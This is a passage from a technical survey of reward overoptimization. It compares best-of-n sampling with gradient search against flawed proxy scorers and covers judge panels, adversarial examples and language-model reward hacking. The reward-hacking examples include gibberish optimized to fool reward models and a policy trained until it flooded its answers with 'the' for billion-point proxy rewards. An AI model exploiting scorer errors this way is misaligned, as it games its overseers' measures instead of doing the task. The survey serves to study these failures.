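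*From Curiosity to Caution* contains a more general version of this model. Candidates are normally distributed with any covariance matrix Σ, and the true reward is a linear function of a few features. The proxy agrees with the true reward on those features but also depends on others. Best-of-n then achieves a fraction 1/√(1 + R) of the true gain from a perfect scorer, where R is the variance of the proxy's error divided by the variance of the true reward, both under the generator. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula. The derivation requires the two sets of features to be uncorrelated under the generator, a condition the paper leaves implicit.

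The largest possible true gain doesn't depend on dimension either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that if true rewards are normally distributed under the base policy, no selection method can raise their average by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations. At a KL of 3.62 nats, the limit is 2.69 standard deviations, and best-of-100 with an almost perfect scorer reaches 2.50.

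Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, faced the same question in a different setting. They wanted to explain why randomly perturbing a trained network's weights, and keeping the best of N perturbations, can improve its performance on a task even when it has a billion weights. A random perturbation in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any useful direction. The cosine of the angle between them shrinks like 1/√D, where D is the number of weights. But if each weight receives noise of a fixed size, the length of the perturbation grows like √D. The two effects cancel, so the expected gain of the best perturbation is about √(2 log N) times a constant that doesn't depend on D.

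The cancellation fails if every perturbation has the same total length, because useless directions then take up part of that length. In the linear model with an error variance of 1 and fixed-length candidates, going from 101 to 10,001 dimensions cuts the gains in both true and proxy reward by a factor of about ten. The gain in true reward is still half the gain in proxy reward, so a larger space makes this search weaker but not more misleading.

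### Nominal and effective dimension

The nominal dimension of a space is the number of coordinates needed to describe a point in it. The effective dimension is the number of directions in which a generator's outputs vary noticeably. A photograph with a million pixels has a nominal dimension in the millions, but photographs vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary grids of pixels.

If the generator's 1,000 error coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the error variance of the scorer with 1,001 coordinates falls from 10 to 0.1. Best-of-100 then gains 2.39 in true reward instead of 0.76, although the scorer and the nominal dimension are the same. A generator with a standard deviation of 1 in ten of the error coordinates and 0 in the other 990 gives exactly the same result.

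*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to panels of judges. A common defence against overoptimization is to average the scores of several reward models, or judges, in the hope that their mistakes cancel. With J judges, each candidate has J errors, which form a point in a J-dimensional space. Only the direction in which all the judges err together affects the average score. Errors in the other directions make the judges disagree but cancel in the average.

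If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J−1)/J).

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the error variance is 1 for one judge and 0.625 for the average of four, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 0.5. If true reward also has variance 1, best-of-32 raises expected true reward by 1.46 with one judge, 1.62 with four and 1.69 with infinitely many. Four judges therefore have the same error variance as 1.6 independent ones. In a test of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that panels of four had an effective size of about 1.5.

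They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if long answers really were better. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a panel is safe to optimize against, and detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality.

The analysis computes covariances over a stated distribution of candidates, so the same panel can have a different effective size with a different generator. When a search uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, the guarantees hold only if the errors remain well behaved given the search's full history. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when a policy trains against the panel.

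Their evidence from real models is modest. They used a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, to generate 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems. They then compared every possible panel from a set of five judges, using 120 of the problems for the final test. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). This was a small part of the possible improvement. Only 3% of the generated answers were correct, but 41% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, and the full panel chose a correct one for only about 10% of the test problems.

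### Gradient search and sampling go in different directions

The linear model allows an exact comparison of gradient search and sampling. Suppose there are two coordinates, with true reward x₁ and proxy reward x₁ + x₂. Gradient ascent on the proxy increases both coordinates equally, so the true reward rises by half as much as the proxy, regardless of the generator.

With sampling, the true reward gained per unit of proxy reward depends on the generator. Suppose x₁ has a standard deviation of 1. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the true reward rises by 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, for each unit of proxy reward. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 2, it rises by only 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. At a proxy gain of 2, the true gain is 1.6 for sampling from the first generator and 0.4 for sampling from the second, compared with 1.0 for gradient search. At the same proxy reward, gradient search is therefore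 worse than sampling when the generator varies little in the direction of the scorer's error, and better when the generator varies a lot in that direction.

The difference between best-of-n sampling and gradient ascent can be much larger when the search space has many dimensions. With 1,001 coordinates and the generator whose error coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1, best-of-100 raises proxy reward by 2.63 and true reward by 2.39. Gradient ascent to the same proxy gain raises true reward by only 0.24.

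In general, if the proxy is the linear function w·x and the generator's outputs are normally distributed with covariance Σ, selecting high scorers moves the average candidate in the direction Σw, while gradient ascent moves it in the direction w. The factor Σ makes selection move the average less in directions where the generator varies little.

The rule also suggests that gradient search will behave like sampling if it runs on the generator's input noise instead of its output. Many generators transform random noise z into an output x. In the linear case, x = Az, with AAᵀ = Σ. Gradient ascent on z moves the noise in the direction Aᵀw, which moves the output in the direction AAᵀw, or Σw. In the example with 1,001 coordinates, gradient search over the noise would therefore gain 2.39 in true reward at a proxy gain of 2.63, the same as best-of-100.

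### What it takes for true reward to fall

In all these examples the gap between proxy and true reward grows, but the true reward never declines. Gao and colleagues showed that independent, normally distributed noise cannot make it decline, so more optimization lowers the true reward only when some other factor is present.

A negative correlation between quality and error is one possibility. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the two are jointly normal, stricter selection raises true reward in proportion to

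(Var(true) + Cov)/(Var(true) + Var(error) + 2·Cov),

where Cov is the covariance between true reward and error. This can be negative only if the error varies more than the true reward does. For example, if the true reward has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their correlation is −0.6, best-of-100 raises the proxy by 4.04 and lowers the true reward by 0.31. The decline begins with the second draw, though, so this addition cannot produce the familiar curve that rises and then falls.

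Curvature in the true reward can produce overoptimization. If the proxy is still x₁ + x₂ but the true reward is x₁ − 0.25·x₂², small values of x₂ barely reduce the true reward, while large ones reduce it a lot. The table gives the change in true reward relative to a single draw.

| Standard deviation of x₂ under the generator | Best of 2 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.50 | +2.17 | +3.27 |
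| 1 | +0.40 | +1.09 | +0.98 |
| 2 | +0.25 | −3.26 | −9.42 |

True reward peaks at about n = 300 with the middle generator and at n = 2 with the widest. With the narrowest, it would peak only after roughly 10²⁸⁰ draws, so no experiment using that generator would detect overoptimization. A gradient search that starts from zero reaches its best true reward at a proxy gain of 4 and loses all of its improvement by a proxy gain of 8, whichever generator is used.

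Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a related case in which both rewards are curved. Their generator is a regression model that produces random guesses at a number. The true reward penalizes a guess's squared distance from the correct value, and the judge penalizes its squared distance from the judge's estimate. More samples always improve accuracy if the judge's estimate is close enough to the correct value, but if it is far off, accuracy improves up to an optimal number of samples and then declines.

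The effect of selecting answers with a judge depends on the generator. Suppose the correct value is 0, the judge's estimate is 1, and the judge selects the guess closest to its estimate. If a generator's guesses have mean −1 and standard deviation 1, the average squared error of the selected guess is 2 with a single guess, falls below 0.5 with five, and then climbs towards 1 as more guesses are added. If the guesses instead have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the error starts at 0.25 and also approaches 1, a fourfold increase.

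Halder and Pehlevan let the number of input features and the number of training examples grow together. When all features have equal variance, dimension affects the average and spread of the generator's guesses through the ratio of features to examples, so doubling both numbers leaves the result unchanged in that limit. Doubling the dimension also left the result unchanged in the linear model when the total error was held fixed.

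Heavy-tailed errors can also make true reward decline, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case. Surprisingly, true reward in that case falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so how error depends on quality can matter more than how often extreme errors occur.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

The earliest measurements of these geometric effects come from research on image classifiers. A classifier's confidence is a proxy for what an image shows, and gradient search against it produces adversarial examples. Researchers were puzzled that classifiers that were very accurate on ordinary images had adversarial examples close to almost every image.

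Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that this needs no unusual explanation. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel of a correctly classified image. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

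With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 in any number of dimensions. The typical distance to the noisy copies, however, is σ√d, which grows with dimension. In three dimensions it is 0.17, which is closer than the nearest error. For the small colour images in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 dimensions, it is 5.54. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of random changes of size 5.54 and still have an error at 1/24 of that distance.

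The linear reward model has the same geometry. In 1,001 dimensions, candidates, including the winner of a best-of-100 draw, typically lie about 31.6 units from the centre. Gradient ascent from the centre matches the winner's proxy reward after moving only 2.51 units. Nearly all of the winner's distance from the centre is in directions that don't affect the proxy reward.

Real classifiers do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error a gradient attack could find. Most images fell close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. In one illustrated case, the predicted distance was 0.081 and the attack found an error at 0.159. In another, the predicted distance was 0.246 and the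 attack found an error at 0.189.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this result to boundaries of any shape. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of noisy images, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows. Doubling the distance from its value at a 1% error rate requires cutting the rate to less than two in a million.

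Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had proved a similar bound for an artificial task called "adversarial spheres". The task is to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√d. At a 1% error rate, this bound is 0.23 in 100 dimensions and 0.10 in 500.

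A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, though some may have existed.

The bound limits how far away errors can be if a model makes any, but a model may make none. A simpler network with a form suited to the task learned a perfect boundary from the same amount of data. When trained on only a million points, this network had wrong values for most of its 500 internal coefficients, but the mistakes cancelled on typical points and it still passed a test of 20 million random samples. Gradient search could find points where the mistakes did not cancel.

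Photographs and handwritten digits are less symmetrical than spheres, so their nominal dimension is a poor guide to how far away errors are. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay in a direction where digits vary a lot. The average distance to the nearest of these errors was 6.59. A second set, in a direction where digits hardly vary, covered only 0.01% of the data, but the average distance to it was 0.084. Random sampling would seldom reveal the second set, although a very small deliberate change would reach it.

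Later studies have varied dimension more systematically but have not settled how it acts. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested several network designs on image datasets with a wide range of input sizes. It identifies high input dimension as a fundamental factor in adversarial examples, but leaves open whether the main cause is network design or the way high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data.

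*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures a different dimension, that of the set of images a network assigns to a class. The experiment started from images of uniformly random pixels and used gradient search to reach that set. The search travelled a shorter distance when the set's dimension was higher, even for images with more than 150,000 nominal dimensions. The relevant quantity for a search from random noise was therefore the size of the accepted region relative to the space around it.

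### Keeping the search among realistic outputs

If a scorer's errors lie mostly outside the generator's usual range, confining gradient search to that range should avoid most of them. Researchers call the set of realistic outputs the data manifold. The idea is hard to test on photographs because nobody can say exactly which altered photographs are still realistic.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoided the problem by creating a dataset. A program turns a list of random numbers into a drawing of a curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. Gradient search could change either the pixels or the random numbers. Changing the numbers always produces another genuine curve, and a program recomputes the correct answer after each change.

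The classifier trained on 66 million drawings and reached 98.75% accuracy. A barely visible attack on the pixels reduced this to 12.86%, while the most effective attack on the underlying numbers reduced it only to 94.8%. Kindermans and Staats describe this as a reduction of more than 90% in adversarial errors. The remaining errors tended to be on harder drawings, in which a slight change to the curve would alter the correct answer.

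They then doubled the width and height of the drawings, which quadrupled the nominal dimension without changing the process that generated the curves. Accuracy under attack on the underlying numbers rose to 98.62%, while the classifier became more vulnerable to attacks on the pixels. Training on noisy drawings restored much of the lost robustness, but for the same change per pixel, accuracy under attack was 88.52%, compared with 92.84% at the lower resolution. The extra pixels therefore made the classifier more vulnerable to unconstrained search but less vulnerable to constrained search. Part of the improvement under constrained search may be due to the sharper drawings, which also made the task easier without any attack.

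The adversarial-spheres experiment shows that staying on the manifold is not always safe. Gilmer and colleagues searched only on the sphere, where every point is a legitimate input, and still found errors in 500 dimensions. The sphere has only one dimension fewer than the space around it, so staying on it barely restricts the search. The curve drawings come from a list of 1,200 numbers, but because the curves are smooth, far fewer numbers would describe their shapes. Confining the search appears to help most when it removes many of the directions in which the scorer is wrong.

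Image generators offer a more practical test. A diffusion model turns a random noise vector into a picture, so a search can adjust the noise to raise a reward while the generator still produces the picture. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that overoptimization still occurred. When the search optimized a score for visual appeal without any other constraint, the pictures developed cartoon-like artifacts and could get worse as the score rose. A penalty that kept the noise statistically similar to a normal random draw prevented this and gave the best results on both the optimized score and two others that the search had not used.

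*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) replaces the penalty with a strict limit. The method splits the noise into spatial frequencies and restricts how much of it can be in each group of frequencies. Across several reward models, this search achieved higher target rewards while preserving four other measures of human preference. Those measures are also learned scores, so they could share some of the target's errors, just as the judges in a panel can.

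The linear model shows why such tests need to examine more than the size of the noise. A vector of 1,001 standard normal numbers has a typical length of 31.6. A search could keep exactly that length but point the whole vector in the direction that most increases the proxy reward. The reward would then be 31.6 standard deviations above average, far beyond what sampling could find. A frequency test would reject this vector because 1,000 of its 1,001 numbers are identical.

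*MIRA* (2025) criticizes another kind of constraint, which keeps the noise close to its starting point, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. It proposes constraining the distribution of the pictures instead. This criticism applies less directly to limits on how random the noise looks, but both kinds of limit on the noise still permit outputs that the generator would almost never produce by chance. Sampling avoids such outputs because it draws each output as often as the generator produces it.

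## Sampling and gradient search against the same scorer

When a proxy is linear and a normally distributed generator varies equally in every direction, gradient search and sampling gain the same true reward for the same proxy reward. Real scorers are nonlinear, so the two methods may differ even when the generator favours no direction. Two experiments kept the scorer fixed and changed only how candidates were found. One used small artificial networks, so the true reward of every point was available. The other used a reward model for language and measured only the proxy.

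### Two small networks in ten dimensions

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen wrote the first simulation in 2019, at a workshop that Garrabrant also attended. Hubinger posted the results in reply to Garrabrant's question.

Their true reward was a small neural network with three hidden layers of ten units, which mapped ten inputs to one output, all between 0 and 1. They first trained it on random data at 1,023 points, because untrained networks were so smooth and similar that a proxy learned them too easily. The proxy was a second network of the same shape, trained on the true rewards of only 50 random points. Each network has 341 parameters, so 50 values leave much of the proxy's behaviour undetermined.

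Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen drew a million points uniformly from the ten-dimensional cube, then moved a copy of each point uphill on the proxy for 50 gradient steps. They sorted both sets into proxy-reward bins 0.02 wide to compare true rewards at nearly equal proxy reward. They did this for ten pairs of networks and averaged the results.

At most levels of proxy reward, the points from gradient search had a lower true reward than the uniform points, as Garrabrant had feared. This is a weaker finding than overoptimization, because a point can have a lower true reward than uniform points with the same proxy reward and still have a higher one than the point where its search began.

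The result reversed when they trained the proxy to match the true reward's slopes instead of its values at the sampled points. The slopes are how fast the true reward changes in each of the ten directions. At equal proxy reward, gradient search now found better points than uniform sampling.

The slopes gave the second proxy more information, since 50 points supply 500 slopes but only 50 values. That alone does not explain the reversal, because both methods used the same proxy within each version of the simulation, and a more accurate proxy should help both. The kind of accuracy seems to matter, since correct slopes help a method that follows slopes.

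### What the equal-proxy comparison can detect

Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen also checked their method by replacing gradient search with best-of-100, repeatedly drawing 100 uniform points and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Within each bin, the selected points had the same average true reward as ordinary uniform points.

Best-of-n selects on proxy reward alone, so within each proxy-reward bin its winners had to have the same average true reward as uniform points, apart from sampling noise and the effect of bin width. The match confirms that the code worked, but it isn't evidence that sampling is safe. Suppose uniform points with a proxy reward of 0.9 have an average true reward of 0.7, while those with a proxy reward of 1.0 average only 0.2. Best-of-n would overoptimize badly as n grew, yet its winners would still match uniform points in every bin.

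The comparison therefore measures where a search ends up among equally scored points, not how high a score it reaches. It also works only where the two sets' scores overlap. If proxy rewards were normally distributed, about 100 of a million uniform points would lie more than 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest would be at about 4.9. There would be no uniform points to compare with any that gradient search pushed beyond that.

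Even with narrow bins, the comparison can be biased if one method's points cluster near a bin's upper edge. Hubinger found a significant bias of this kind with wide bins. At the final width, the two sets' average proxy rewards differed by at most 0.01 within a bin, which Hubinger considered negligible.

The moving points may also have left the cube, because Hubinger describes no step that kept them inside. Each gradient step moved a point by 0.1 times the proxy's slope. On a constant slope of 0.2, fifty steps would raise the proxy by 0.2 and move the point by 1, the cube's full width. If all ten coordinates shared that movement equally, only about 2% of random starting points would still be inside. Neither network had any training data outside the cube, so part of the difference may come from points in a region where the proxy was never trained to match the true reward. But points could also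 leave the cube with the slope-trained proxy, and gradient search did better with that proxy, so leaving the cube does not by itself make the search worse.

### Errors in value and errors in slope

In a reply to Garrabrant, John Maxwell thought the answer depended almost entirely on the shapes of the true reward and the error. Gradient search works only if the error is smooth, since independent noise at every point has no slope to follow. If a smooth error has many narrow peaks with broad bases, gradient search will tend to climb them, while random sampling will rarely land on one.

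Maxwell's argument compares the slopes of the true reward and the proxy's error. The proxy's slope is the sum of the two, so gradient search mostly follows whichever is larger. Sampling depends instead on how much their values vary. An error can be small but steep, or large but nearly flat, so it may affect one method more than the other.

Suppose the true reward is sin(x), and the generator draws x uniformly between 0 and 20π. The table shows what share of an increase in proxy reward is real improvement, on average, for two possible errors in the proxy. For sampling, this share is the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy. For a very small gradient step, it is the same ratio calculated from their slopes.

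| Error added to the true reward | Real share, sampling | Real share, first gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1·sin(20x), small but steep | 99% | 20% |
| 3·cos(0.1x), large but nearly flat | 10% | 92% |

This could explain both of Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's results. A proxy fitted to values should have small errors in value near its training points, but its slopes there can still be wrong. A proxy fitted to slopes should point in roughly the right direction, though small slope errors can add up to a large error in value across the cube. The simulation did not measure errors in value and slope separately, so this explanation is untested.

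Maxwell also argued that an error of roughly constant size, unrelated to quality, is no reason to optimize less. A version of this is easy to prove. If the error never exceeds b in either direction, the point with the highest proxy reward has a true reward at most 2b below the best available. If b is 0.1, fully optimizing the proxy loses at most 0.2 of true reward. The guarantee covers only the proxy's global maximum, and gradient search may stop at a lower local maximum.

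The argument's weak point is its assumption that the scorer's errors have a constant size across inputs. Maxwell pointed out that a learned scorer's errors are likely to be larger on inputs unlike its training data. The highest-scoring inputs may then be far from that data, and their high scores may be mostly error.

### Starting from a point that is already good

In response to Maxwell's argument, the follow-up post *Constructing Goodhart* suggested replacing random functions with a causal structure in which a proxy is only one of several things that determine the goal.

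Its example is a story about Soviet nail factories that officials judged by the number of nails they made. The value of the nails also depends on their size and strength. Adding machines changes only the number of nails, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to use. Changing the mould affects both number and size, and a factory that wants a higher count will choose a smaller mould. This conflict could not arise if the factory's choices affected the goal only through the proxy.

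The harm also depends on the starting point. A randomly chosen mould is as likely to be too large as too small, and shrinking one that makes giant, useless nails improves both the number of nails and their size. These goals conflict once a factory has made all the easy improvements and can improve one only by sacrificing the other, a state economists call Pareto optimal. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that most real systems start near this state because people rarely leave free improvements unused. Even then, optimizing the proxy can help for a while, as it would in a factory that makes too few nails because of needless perfectionism.

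A reader named Miguel reduced the idea to two variables. The true reward is x + y, but only x, the proxy, can be measured, and x² + y² is constrained. Suppose the constraint is x² + y² ≤ 2, a disc. The true reward is highest at (1, 1), where it is 2. The proxy is highest at (1.41, 0), where the true reward is only 1.41. A gradient search on x that starts at (0, 0.5) and stays inside the disc raises the true reward from 0.5 to 1.82 before it reaches the edge. It then slides along the edge to the highest x, and the true reward falls to 1.41.

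In the same disc, the true reward from best-of-n can rise or fall as n grows, depending on the generator. The table gives the average true reward of the candidate with the highest x for two generators. One covers the disc evenly, and the other produces only points on the edge between (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), where a higher x means a lower y.

| Generator | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
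| Whole disc | 0 | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Edge only | 1.80 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.41 |

With the same scorer, selection steadily improves the first generator's output and worsens the second's, though the second generator is better at every n. If gradient search starts from points spread evenly over the disc, it gives the same average true reward as sampling at equal proxy reward, because by symmetry y averages zero at every value of x under either method. The decline in this example comes from starting with candidates that are already good, as people usually do when they optimize a trained model's output.

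### Strength, basins and dimension

Another commenter thought the main difference was that local search is a far stronger optimizer. If an engineer samples rocket designs until a person approves one, that design will probably only just pass, whereas local search will produce one with very high approval. The commenter estimated from the success of image classifiers with millions of weights that gradient descent can supply between thousands and trillions of bits of optimization. Even 1,000 bits is equivalent to choosing the best of about 10³⁰¹ samples.

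In the simulation, the methods gave different results even at equal proxy reward, so strength cannot be the whole explanation. In practice, though, someone using gradient search has no reason to stop at the proxy reward that sampling would have reached, so the difference in strength could still matter more than the difference that Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen measured.

Local search might also be safer than sampling for some problems. One reply compared it to water running downhill in the United States, which is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley from a random starting place, although Death Valley is lower. The chance that sampling finds a region is proportional to the region's size, while the chance that local search finds it is proportional to the size of the basin that drains into it. A working rocket probably has many almost-working neighbours that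 lead to it. A design that wins approval by spelling out a message to the person judging it is more fragile, so local search may be less likely to find it. Other commenters noted that one can construct problems that favour either method.

Vanessa Kosoy considered a special case in which the candidates are the possible weights of a neural network. The proxy is accuracy on the training data and the true reward is accuracy on new data. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between them based on how rich a set of functions the network can represent. For typical networks, this bound is far too loose to explain how few examples they need in practice. Gradient search over a very large space therefore produces smaller gaps than the size of the space alone would suggest.

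The simulation provides no evidence about dimension, because Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen used ten inputs throughout. Adding inputs while keeping 50 training points would also make the proxy less accurate, so a fair test would have to control for that. Ten pairs of networks is also a small sample, even with a million points for each pair. Manheim tried a similar simulation with random polynomials and could not learn anything useful from it.

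### One reward model and three sources of text

A language model outputs a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reward model scores the whole sequence. Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model with about seven billion parameters, have the kind of heavy tail that can make a KL penalty fail. They scored text from three sources.

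| Source of text | Length | Sample | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random tokens | 1,024 tokens | 30,000 sequences | Slight right skew, more extreme values than a normal distribution |
| Llama 7B-chat, a language model | Up to 133 tokens | 16,000 sequences | Roughly normal, with a left skew |
| Gradient-guided search | 133 tokens | Text chosen for its high score | Best score 2.24 |

The scores of Llama's text showed no sign of a heavy tail. The scores of random tokens were harder to interpret. One outlier in a plot against an exponential distribution could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimator, a standard measure of how slowly a tail shrinks, was near 0.20 for the highest scores. Under the estimator's usual definition, 0.20 corresponds to a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls like x⁻⁵. But the top 500 of 30,000 draws from an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed,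 give about the same value. Kwa and colleagues considered the estimate consistent with a light tail.

They gave more weight to the result for Llama, because a trained language model is a more realistic base policy than uniformly random tokens. So the apparent tail of one scorer's scores depended on the generator. But the two samples also differed in length, and random sequences of 133 tokens would have been a cleaner comparison. The scorer mattered too, since the scores that a smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave to random sequences of 1,024 tokens looked approximately normal.

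The best of 16,000 answers represents about 8.7 nats of optimization, so the Llama sample gives little information about rarer text. Kwa and colleagues used the guided search to look further into the tail. The search uses the reward model's gradients to change tokens. It produces selected examples without showing how common such text is, so its scores can't be used to measure the tail of a distribution. Kwa and colleagues calculated the text's probability under Llama to judge how rare it was.

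The tail of the error distribution also affects best-of-n. In a separate simulation with artificial scores, Kwa and colleagues raised n up to 65,536. True reward kept rising when the errors were normally distributed. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually began to fall around n = 100 or n = 1,000, even though in those cases the standard deviation of the true reward was twice that of the error.

### The price of a very unlikely text

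The best text from the search scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for Llama's own output. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70, so Llama would produce it about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. The log-probability averages about −10.1 nats per token, close to the −10.4 expected from choosing each token uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000.

Kwa and colleagues then considered a policy that behaves like Llama 99% of the time and returns this text the other 1%. If α is the share of the time that the policy uses the text and q is its probability under Llama, the KL divergence is approximately α·log(α/q). With α = 0.01, the calculation is

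KL ≈ 0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 0.01 · 1,335.09 = 13.35 nats.

The gain in average proxy reward is

0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019.

The paper gives the gain as 0.02571, which comes from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. Correcting this strengthens its conclusion that the policy's KL divergence increases greatly for almost no gain in reward.

Best-of-n reaches 13.35 nats at about n = 1.7 million. If the scores of Llama's answers stayed normally distributed that far into the tail, the selected answer would score about five standard deviations above average. Sampling would then raise the score much more than gradient search does at the same KL divergence.

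Using the text less often doesn't help, because the KL divergence and the reward gain shrink almost in proportion. At α = 0.0001, the policy gains 0.0002 points of reward for 0.13 nats of KL divergence. To gain one point per nat, it would need an equally improbable text that scored about 1,300 points above average. A heavy-tailed reward would produce such scores, but this search found nothing close to them.

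A KL penalty would stop a policy from using the text, but it wouldn't protect a system that runs gradient search directly on the scorer, because that search can find the text however unlikely Llama is to produce it. The experiment also didn't measure true reward, so it can't show whether the text was worse than Llama's answers with similar scores.

Kwa and colleagues also built a scorer that did reward extreme text. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, against this proxy using reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty that adjusted towards a fixed target. Midway through training, the model used "the" more often than normal but still wrote reasonable text. Later its answers were full of the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Limiting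 the size of the rewards would have prevented this. The error was also easy to find through training, because ordinary text already contains "the" and its frequency could increase gradually.

### Later tests on unusual text

When answers are very short, researchers can score every possible answer instead of choosing a search method. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including word fragments, bits of code and emoji.

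Even an exhaustive search found sensible answers at the top of one small Gemma-based model's ranking, such as "love", "felicity" and "wonder". But the ten models ranked tokens very differently, despite being trained for similar purposes, and they tended to overvalue frequent tokens. A language model is already likely to write those tokens, so ordinary sampling would often encounter this error. Exhaustive scoring soon becomes impossible for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows more than 65 billion two-token answers.

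For longer text, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave average scores of −3.42 to random strings, 17.48 to good reference answers, and at least 33.64 to gibberish optimized against it. Being unusual was not enough to earn a high score, and the strings that did score highly were too rare for random sampling to find.

Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that some approve empty or adversarial answers. It also describes a reward model for individual reasoning steps that resisted gradient-based attacks but failed when a language model trained against it. About 43% of the reward gained in that training disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers, which means much of the gain had come from wording.

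A scorer can thus withstand one kind of search and fail under another. Reinforcement learning starts from text the policy already writes and reinforces whatever earns more reward. In a controlled study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, how much a scoring error reduced accuracy depended on how much extra reward the error gave and how often the policy triggered it at the start of training. Gradient search can find an error that the policy would never trigger, but it may miss one that the policy triggers regularly.

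## Language-model experiments with a known true reward

Most measurements of overoptimization in language models follow the design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which a gold reward model replaces human judges.

### The 2022 scaling laws

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. A policy answered prompts like those in that project, and Gao and colleagues compared pairs of answers, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, set 10% aside for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

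They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies using best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000, and separately using PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one scored highest by a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, and it had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are often this erratic, and smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts. The gold reward model is also only a stand-in for quality, since it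 scored the pothole answer above the sponge.

On average, the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the gain in gold score over the unoptimized policy in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The other rows of the table follow from them by algebra.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − β·d) | d(α − β·log d) |
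| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

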